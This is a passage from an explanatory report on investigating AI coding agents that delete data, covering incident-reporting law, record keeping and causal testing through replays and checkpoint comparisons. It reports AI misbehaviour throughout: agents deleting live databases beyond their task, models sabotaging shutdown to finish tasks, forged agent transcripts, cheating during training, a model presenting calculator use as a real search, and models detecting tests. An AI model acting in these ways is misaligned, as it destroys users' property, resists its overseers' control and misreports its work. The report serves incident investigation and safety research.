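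The agents in the viral stories would usually fall outside Article 73. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists recruitment, credit, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement among the sensitive uses. An agent that maintains booking software for car-rental firms does not obviously belong in any of these.

Developers of general-purpose AI models that pose "systemic risk" have a separate EU duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The systemic-risk category is based on a model's high-impact capabilities. According to Legal 500, the rules for general-purpose models apply from August 2025, and the Commission can fine their developers from August 2026.

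The Act's definition of a serious incident includes "serious harm to property", as Sidhu and colleagues point out, but does not mention data. A permanent loss of data that ruined a company might qualify. The PocketOS incident probably would not, because Railway recovered the database, although the incident did disrupt customers.

Developers that have signed the EU's code of practice for these models accept more detailed duties. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists what their reports must include, such as the chain of events, the model's involvement and a root cause analysis. The first report is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. Updates are due every four weeks until the developer resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. Ezell and colleagues quote an earlier draft of the code, under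 which developers would report the factors that contributed to the model's harmful outputs. Training could be one of those factors, but a developer could discuss it in a paragraph without providing a checkpoint or a scoring rule.

The AI Office has a stronger power under the 2026 regulation. It can order the companies it supervises to keep all data and documents it considers necessary to assess their compliance, and to give it access to their AI systems. These orders could presumably cover some training records. But the AI Office may use what it collects only for the purposes of the Act, so a customer in Crane's position could not count on seeing it.

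California's SB 53 applies to developers of the most advanced models and concerns much graver events. Sidhu and colleagues summarise its four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model and it causes death or injury.
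- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

The developer has 15 days to report such an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. An ordinary database deletion fits none of the four categories, even if the agent behaved very badly.

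New York's RAISE Act adopts the same definition. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, the legal news site Mondaq reported in April 2026. An earlier version required reporting only for critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or a billion dollars in damage, which would also have excluded the PocketOS incident.

The OECD's common reporting framework, published in 2025, is a voluntary set of 29 criteria. Its definition of an incident includes harm to property even when the harm isn't serious, so a lost database fits more easily than it would under a definition limited to serious harm. The criteria cover how much autonomy the system had, whether several systems interacted, and whether AI was the direct cause or a contributing factor. Reporters can also describe failures in the data, the model or the wider system.

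| Rule | Who reports | Would an ordinary data loss count? | Does a report require training records? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers, probably from December 2027 or August 2028 | Rarely, because most coding agents fall outside the category | No |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Model developers, since August 2025 | Only if it amounted to serious harm to property | No, though a root cause analysis could discuss training |
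| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models, from January 2027 | No | No |
| OECD framework | Anyone who chooses to use it | Possibly | No |

### What a standard report leaves out

This is difficult partly because nobody has settled what an incident report is for. Sidhu and colleagues found that some frameworks are meant to collect enough information to explain a failure, while others mainly identify cases that deserve investigation. The Commission's draft form for high-risk systems covers serial numbers and software versions, followed by open questions such as "What is the likely cause?" A proposal from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls for more technical documentation.

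Sidhu and colleagues offer their own template, which asks what the system did and tells the reporter to save causal explanations for a later section. Reporters mark dates and losses as known, estimated or unknown, and can choose "unknown" as the cause. If Crane had used it on the first day, he could have reported the deletion as known and the amount of permanently lost data as unknown. Railway's later recovery would then have updated his report instead of contradicting it.

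The template is less suited to working out why an agent deleted something. It requires the model's version but has no field for the harness's version or the full system prompt. Its list of intended uses includes facial recognition and medical diagnosis but not coding, so most of the deletion stories would go under "other". A reporter can tick "model issue" or "data issue", but neither would show whether the deletion came from a careless habit or was a mistake any model might make.

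The same work includes monitoring guidelines that would preserve more evidence. Companies would record inputs, outputs, model versions and settings, and keep a dated history of model updates, fine-tuning and changes to the agent's tools. They would also store logs so that tampering can be detected, which matters because METR found forged transcripts among the agents in the Hugging Face attack.

These guidelines cover the period after a company releases a system, so developers could follow them without keeping training environments or practice attempts. Records kept under the guidelines would help an investigator establish that an updated model behaved differently, but might not show which part of the update caused the difference.

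User reports are also needed to supplement automatic monitoring. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. The developer's software may classify an agent's deletion as routine maintenance, while the user knows at once that the files were valuable. Other industries routinely collect reports of near misses, but AI has no widely used system for this. A user who stops an agent just before it deletes a database therefore has few places to report it, even though the report would be useful evidence.

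### Objections to disclosure

Privacy is probably the most serious objection to keeping and sharing these records. A coding session can contain passwords, customers' names and unreleased code, none of which the customers agreed to show an investigator. Sidhu and colleagues note that removing names may not be enough, because attackers can sometimes recover sensitive details from anonymised data. Storing records for longer also increases the amount of data a thief could steal.

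Redacting logs before sharing them helps, but careless redaction can remove evidence of the cause. If an agent deleted "test_orders" because it took the name to mean test data, replacing the name with "database 1" would hide the mistake. The investigator could use a substitute such as "test_records", or examine the original under a confidentiality agreement. Keeping logs only briefly by default, with a quick way to preserve a session after an incident, also seems better than keeping everything or nothing.

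Developers have good reason to protect their training methods too. A competitor could learn a lot from a set of environments and scoring rules, and if the rules were published, a dishonest developer could use them to train a model to pass safety tests. But an investigator doesn't need to publish those records. METR's investigators examined confidential records at OpenAI and still published their findings, and investigators could do the same with training records.

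When access is confidential, readers must trust investigators whose evidence they can't see. Ezell and colleagues warn that regulators may lack the expertise to analyse such material, and that there are few ways to hold private investigations accountable. Investigators could partly remedy this by publishing which records they requested, which they received and who chose the samples. Readers would then know whether the developer had selected the evidence, and investigators wouldn't have to reveal any scoring rules.

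Storage costs are a weaker objection to keeping ordinary logs than to keeping training records. If a session's log takes up 2 megabytes, the logs of a million sessions take up about 2 terabytes, as much as one checkpoint of a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each. Asking a developer to keep every checkpoint forever would be unreasonable. But keeping a few from each stage of training while the model is in use, along with the much smaller scoring rules, would still let an investigator make some of the important comparisons.

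Reporting also takes time, and a form long enough to explain a deletion could discourage people from reporting one. Sidhu and colleagues would therefore ask for basic facts first and add detail in later reports if necessary. That works only if the evidence still exists when someone asks for it. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission wants companies to track relevant information before an incident, because it is often scattered, overwritten or lost by the time a company learns of one.

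Companies may still worry that a detailed report will help someone sue them. Act legal writes that the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, but doubts whether this will hold in practice. Ezell and colleagues say that uncertainty about liability can discourage full reporting. Keeping good records may therefore increase a company's legal risk, unless the law also penalises failing to keep them.

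## How could those records be used to test whether training was the cause?

In the opening section's invented case, a developer at a shop asked an agent to clear out old test data. The harness cut that morning's orders from a list the agent checked, and the agent deleted the live database. Suppose an investigator has the session's log, a copy of the database from a minute before the deletion, the harness, the exact model and checkpoints from the model's developer. The investigator could restore the session and run four tests.

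| Test | What the investigator changes | What the result can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Replay the session | Nothing | How often this model deletes the database in this situation |
| Replay it with one alteration | The instructions, the permission settings or the harness | Whether that factor affects the rate |
| Replay it with an earlier checkpoint | The model's weights | Whether a stage of training, taken as a whole, affects the rate |
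| Repeat the training with destruction penalised, then replay | One scoring rule | Whether the lack of a penalty affects the rate |

### Restoring the session

Restoring the files is not enough to reproduce a run exactly. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) restored exact snapshots of a test environment whose tools sometimes failed at random, then let a fixed script continue in place of a model. The continuation differed from the original run in 9 of 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when they failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had not recorded the position in the random number sequence that decided which tools failed. Saving that position as well removed every difference.

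Five copies restored from the same snapshot always matched, so comparing them would not have revealed the error, and an investigator has to compare a restored run with the original. The differences between the two never changed the final result in this experiment, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not measure whether such differences would affect a model's choices.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) rebuilds a past state by repeating every recorded action and checking that each result matches the log exactly. This works in its simulated shop, where the same action always has the same result. On an ordinary computer screen, timing can make a replay diverge from the saved run. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) describes retrying such replays up to three times and excluding cases where they fail. Those exclusions could matter in an accident investigation, because a slow or unreliable service may have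 contributed to the accident.

The investigator also has to choose where to start the replay. If it begins after the agent has written that it will delete the database, nearly every run will probably end in a deletion. If it begins with the developer's request, some runs may never reach the database. A good starting point here is just after the shortened list arrived, before the agent reasoned about it. An earlier step is often more useful to examine than the last one. Canale and Soulis asked models to repair failed runs by replacing a single action, and one strong model scored 17.1 points lower when it had to replace the final action.

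### Replaying it unchanged

A model's output is partly random, so the same agent may delete the database in one replay and ask a question in the next. If it deletes the database in 6% of replays, for example, then 6% is an estimate of how likely the model is to do so in this situation.

The unchanged replays are also a baseline for the later tests. If the investigator rewords the request and the agent spares the database once, that is very weak evidence that the rewording mattered, because the agent would have spared the database 94% of the time without the new wording. Canale and Soulis call their baseline a placebo. They repeat the agent's own action, let the agent continue five times, and subtract the success rate of those runs from the rate after the altered action.

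If 300 replays produce no deletions, the true deletion rate is unlikely to be well above 1%, but it could still be about 1%. At a rate of 1%, 300 replays would produce no deletions about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). The original deletion may have been a rare outcome, or the replays may lack something that contributed to it in the real session.

### Changing one thing at a time

The investigator could next remove the system prompt's line about not stopping for questions, replace the password with a read-only one, or have the harness pass on the complete list of orders. Each change needs its own set of replays. With the read-only password, the investigator should count attempted deletions, since none could succeed.

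The complete list also makes the model's input longer, and the extra length alone might affect its behaviour. Adding the same amount of irrelevant text in another set of replays would test that. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe this kind of control, along with a test that keeps the words the same but changes where they seem to come from. They cite an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which models were 23 to 93 percentage points more likely to correct a false claim when it seemed to come from a user, a tool or memory than when it appeared as their own reasoning. If the shop's agent had written "this is only the test database" early in the session, the same effect could have made it less likely to correct the mistake later.

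Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* shows how much such changes can alter the interpretation of troubling behaviour. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, had reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism so they could finish a set of maths problems. That could be a sign of a drive to survive. Google DeepMind's researchers built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Partway through the problems, the model learned that asking for the next one would shut down its machine. The researchers counted it as complying only if it asked for the next problem straight away. They ran 1,000 episodes of each version.

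| Version of the test | Episodes in which the model complied |
|---|---|
| The instructions do not mention a shutdown | 7% |
| The instructions warn of a possible shutdown and tell the model to allow it | 84% |
| The instructions add that allowing the shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The model also learns that it will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| The original instructions, with the shutdown after the task is finished | 100% |

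The researchers concluded that the model was mostly trying to finish its task under ambiguous instructions. They did not rule out a mild preference for self-preservation and noted that more episodes might reveal some resistance. By the same calculation as before, even if 1,000 episodes showed no resistance, the true rate could still be about 0.3%.

A reader objected in the comments that a clear order may override the model's reasoning for avoiding a shutdown, so obedience doesn't show that the reasoning was absent. One of the researchers replied that trying to finish the assigned task was enough to explain the results. The objection holds for deletions. If adding "never delete anything without asking" stopped the shop's agent, that would show how to prevent the deletion, but training could still have made the model inclined to delete when its instructions didn't mention it. Google DeepMind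 tested Gemini with different instructions but didn't compare differently trained versions, so its results can't show what part training played.

The wording and position of an instruction also matter. Palisade's clarified instructions did not eliminate resistance to shutdown, and Google DeepMind found them less effective than the instructions it wrote itself. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* describes more than 100,000 trials that Palisade later ran on thirteen models. The models were less likely to obey an instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. An investigator should therefore try several wordings and positions before concluding that an instruction made no difference.

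Software can do much of this work. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that looks for odd behaviour in other models and edits their prompts to find an explanation, for one or two dollars per investigation. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in 1 of 30. In another, a model invented a file name because its system prompt forbade any other text. Without that rule, it reported that the file was missing.

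Thirty replays are plenty to detect a difference as large as 26 versus 1, but too few to study our deletion. If an agent deletes the database 6% of the time, there is still about a 16% chance (0.94^30) of seeing no deletions in 30 replays. Karvonen and colleagues also say that their explanations do not cover which training data produced the behaviour.

### Comparing checkpoints

To test the effect of training, the investigator could run the same session with checkpoints from just before and just after a stage of reinforcement learning. Suppose the earlier one deletes the database in 2% of replays and the later one in 6%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the investigator needs about 370 replays of each checkpoint:

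(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.06 × 0.94) ÷ (0.06 − 0.02)² ≈ 370

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The second bracket measures how much the counts vary by chance. Rarer acts take far more replays to compare. Distinguishing a deletion rate of 0.02% from one of 0.06% would take about 39,000 replays per checkpoint, so it makes sense to start from a situation where deletion is fairly likely.

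A reliable difference would show that the stage made the model more likely to delete this database, but not why. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) compares an agent's behaviour on the same tasks before and after reinforcement learning, and the later checkpoint mostly explored more and used more tools. An agent that issues more commands has more chances to issue a bad one. If each command has a 0.2% chance of deleting the database, a replay with 10 commands ends in a deletion about 2% of the time, and a replay with 30 commands about 6% of the time. The stage could therefore make deletions more common without making the agent any less careful with each command. Counting deletions per command as well as per replay would help to reveal this.

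The result may also depend on the situation. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, ordinary reinforcement learning on coding increased one model's cheating on one set of problems but reduced both models' cheating on another. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) reports that a model called OLMo switched to a different software library in 41% of runs of a coding test at first, and in 22% after 1,200 steps of training that rewarded cheating. That figure is uncertain because the test used few checkpoints and small samples. Still, an investigator who tests only the shop's session can't say whether the stage made the model more destructive in general.

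The earlier checkpoint may be too weak to find the database and the password by itself. Starting both checkpoints from the restored session avoids this problem, but the earlier one then continues a history it would not have written. The earlier checkpoint might also delete less often only because it can't work out the command. The investigator should check how often each checkpoint finishes the task, and repeat the comparison on an easier version of the task.

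At OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) measured how inaccurate such replays can be in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took the openings of real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, had a newer model write the next reply, and compared its rates of misbehaviour with those seen after release. For GPT-5.4, using the older model's conversations produced errors of up to about 2.5-fold. Differences between the replay software and the real product could produce larger errors. In the worst case, the predicted rate at which GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator and present this as a real search was 1.7 per 100,000 replies, but the rate after release was 35.2. An error of that size could easily create or hide a threefold difference between checkpoints unless it affected both equally.

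### Outside services and models that notice a test

The investigator can't repeatedly send deletion requests to a live service such as Railway, or take back an email, but a simulator can stand in for the service. Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate the tools in coding sessions by OpenAI's staff, then asked a second model which of two continuations was real. At first, the second model mistook the simulated one for the real one in 11.6% of pairs. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the simulator could consult the original session, the code as it was at the time, past tool responses and read-only copies of outside services.

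That is encouraging, but the original session is less helpful once the replay diverges from it. If the shop's agent looks for a backup, for example, the simulator may have to make up the result, which could determine whether the agent deletes the database.

A model may also detect that it is in a test. Williams and colleagues used a detector that classified at least 98.9% of sessions from ordinary evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for replays of real conversations was much closer to 5.4%. In Google DeepMind's experiment, Gemini's output raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge in 33% of the episodes in which it did not comply. There were fewer such episodes when the instructions had warned of a shutdown, and the figure for those was 89%.

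This is a particular problem for the learned-carelessness hypothesis. The later checkpoint might delete more only because it is better at recognising a simulation, and it might be careful in a real shop. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) suggests a check. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute took tasks from their colleagues' real work with Claude Code and reran them in evaluation software. This helps to show whether a model can recognise a test from the task itself or from its surroundings.

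### Training the model again

To isolate one feature of the training environment, the developer has to go back to the checkpoint from before that training stage and repeat the stage with only that feature changed. For example, the developer trains one copy with the original scoring and another that loses points whenever it destroys something it was not asked to destroy, then runs both through the shop's session. Rewording the request can't isolate the feature because it leaves the weights unchanged, and comparing the original checkpoints can't because it tests everything in the stage at once.

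Suppose the copy trained with the original scoring again deletes the database in 6% of replays, while the penalised copy does so in 2%, the same rate as before the stage. The developer could then conclude that the rise would not have happened if the scoring had penalised destruction. If the penalised copy's rate fell to 0.5%, the penalty would also have reduced a tendency that existed before the stage.

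The penalty tests only part of the learned-carelessness hypothesis, which is that agents become careless by training in sandboxes where nothing of value is lost. Another copy could train in an environment where deleting the wrong thing makes later work fail, with no explicit penalty. A separate copy could train on the original tasks with the broken ones repaired, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's investigations point to broken tasks. These changes may have different effects. *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (2026) compares penalising agents for cheating with repairing the environments that let them cheat. Over 160 training steps, repair led to better results on new coding tasks. The comparison is about cheating, so it doesn't show which change would do more to prevent deletions.

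Developers often make several changes to training at once, as OpenAI did before GPT-4o became too flattering. Researchers can test each change by training a separate copy of the model with it, but the changes may matter only in combination. Testing every combination of three changes takes eight copies, including one with none of the changes.

Each version of the training also needs more than one run. *My FAULT* (2026) reports that the share of agents' actions that had no effect fell from 3.0% to 1.7% in a training run with penalties for unhelpful steps, and rose from 2.6% to 3.8% in a comparison run without them. It cautions that these trends come from a single run of each kind and do not isolate the penalties' effect. More replays of the finished models can't solve this. If repeating the same training with different random numbers gives deletion rates anywhere from 3% to 9%, a gap between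 two individual runs may be luck, however precisely the investigator measures it.

Repeating a large model's training several times would be very expensive. A developer could use a smaller model or a shorter stage of training instead, but would have to argue that the result applies to the model that deleted the database.

Methods that trace behaviour to individual training examples might help the developer decide what to change. Influence functions, for example, estimate how a model's output would differ if one example had been given more or less weight in training. They might identify practice attempts that made the deletion command more likely. But the estimates are approximate, and a habit learned over thousands of similar attempts may depend very little on any one of them. In reinforcement learning, removing one attempt would also have changed the attempts the model made afterwards. For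 now, these methods seem more useful for suggesting which environments to test than for establishing a cause.

### Did training cause this particular deletion?

Suppose all the tests show that the stage raised the deletion rate from 2% to 6%. The shop's deletion might still have happened without the stage, because the earlier checkpoint sometimes deletes the database too.

Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, distinguish between asking what effects a cause has and asking what caused a particular effect. Here, the first question is how reinforcement learning changes deletion rates, and the second is whether it caused this deletion. They illustrate the difference with a lawsuit in which more than three thousand women claimed that the cholesterol drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. The women had to show both that the drug can cause diabetes and that it had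 caused theirs. The court was willing to consider the general claim only for the highest dose, and held that the women in the two test cases could not establish that the drug had caused their diabetes.

*From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) cites the philosopher John Stuart Mill's 1843 warning that the causes of effects are generally harder to study than the effects of causes. One reason is that there may be no unknown event to discover. An investigator can check a log to find out whether compaction removed an instruction. But everyone already knows that the training took place and that the agent deleted the database. To tell whether the training caused the deletion, an investigator would need to know what would have happened in the same session without it, which nobody can observe.

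Data can still set limits on the answer. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define the probability that a cause was necessary, usually called the probability of causation. Here it is the chance that the deletion would not have happened without the stage, given that both occurred. If p1 is the rate after the stage and p0 the rate before it, the lower bound is:

(p1 − p0) ÷ p1 = (0.06 − 0.02) ÷ 0.06 ≈ 67%

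The upper bound is (1 − p0) ÷ p1, or 100% if that is smaller. Here it is 100%.

To see where these numbers come from, suppose 1,000 sessions each have a fixed outcome under each checkpoint. The later checkpoint deletes the database in 60 of them and the earlier one in 20. The replays don't show how many of the 20 are also among the 60. If training prevented some deletions as well as causing others, the overlap is less than 20.

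| Deletions that training prevented | Deletions that would happen either way | Deletions that training caused | Probability of causation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 40 | 40 ÷ 60 = 67% |
| 10 | 10 | 50 | 50 ÷ 60 = 83% |
| 20 | 0 | 60 | 60 ÷ 60 = 100% |

Training is more likely to be the cause if it also prevented deletions, because each prevented deletion is one that only the earlier checkpoint would have made. That leaves fewer of the later checkpoint's 60 deletions that would have happened anyway. For the same reason, an average effect of zero doesn't rule out training as the cause. If both checkpoints deleted the database 6% of the time, the bounds would be 0% and 100%, because training could have caused as many deletions as it prevented.

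Earlier work extended such bounds to outcomes with more than two values. *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation* (Shu and Li, 2026) proves that the extended bounds are as tight as the data allow. An investigator could use them to treat temporary and permanent data loss as separate outcomes.

The bounds hold only if nothing else that affects deletion differs between the two groups of sessions. Replays can meet this condition because the investigator gives both checkpoints the same session. A comparison of customers' reports about two versions probably wouldn't, since people may give a newer model harder tasks. The replays must also resemble the real session closely enough for their deletion rates to apply to it. The exact figure of 67% also assumes that training never prevented a deletion.

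The rates are estimates too. With 370 replays of each checkpoint, the investigator might see 7 deletions before the stage and 22 after it. The 95% confidence interval for the lower bound on the probability that the stage caused this deletion would then run from about 26% to 86%. That would show that the stage had an effect, but not that it probably caused this deletion. If the rates stayed at 2% and 6%, the investigator would need about 1,600 replays of each checkpoint for the whole interval to lie above 50%.

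Tian and Pearl note that courts have often assigned responsibility only when an exposure more than doubled a risk, which puts the lower bound on the probability that the exposure was the cause above 50%. If training less than doubled the rate, it could still be the probable cause, but the data would not prove it.

Details of the case can change the answer. Suppose the 2% and 6% are averages over two equally common situations. In one, the harness cuts the list of orders short, and the stage raises the deletion rate from 1% to 11%. In the other, the list is complete, and the stage lowers the rate from 3% to 1%. The shop's list was cut short, so the lower bound for its deletion is 10 ÷ 11, or about 91%. For a shop whose agent saw the whole list, the bound would be zero.

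The investigator also has to say what would have replaced the training. Dawid and Musio point out that asking whether a patient became ill because she took 80 milligrams of a drug rather than 40 is different from asking whether she became ill because she took it at all. The developer is very unlikely to have released a model without its reinforcement learning, so a fairer comparison may be with the penalised copy. If that copy deleted the database in 3% of replays, the lower bound would be 50%.

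Even with perfect replays, an investigator would have to choose whether luck carries over into the imagined session. If it carries over as far as possible, the later checkpoint deletes the database in every session where the earlier one does, and the probability that this stage of training caused the deletion is 67%. If the imagined session gets fresh luck, the earlier checkpoint spares the database 98% of the time, so the probability is 98%. Giving both checkpoints the same random numbers doesn't remove the choice, because the same number can select different words from different models. Dawid and Musio call the choice of what to hold fixed "a matter of imagination rather than science". Both figures are above 50%, so if the rates are accurate, the investigator could still conclude that this stage of training probably caused the shop's deletion.
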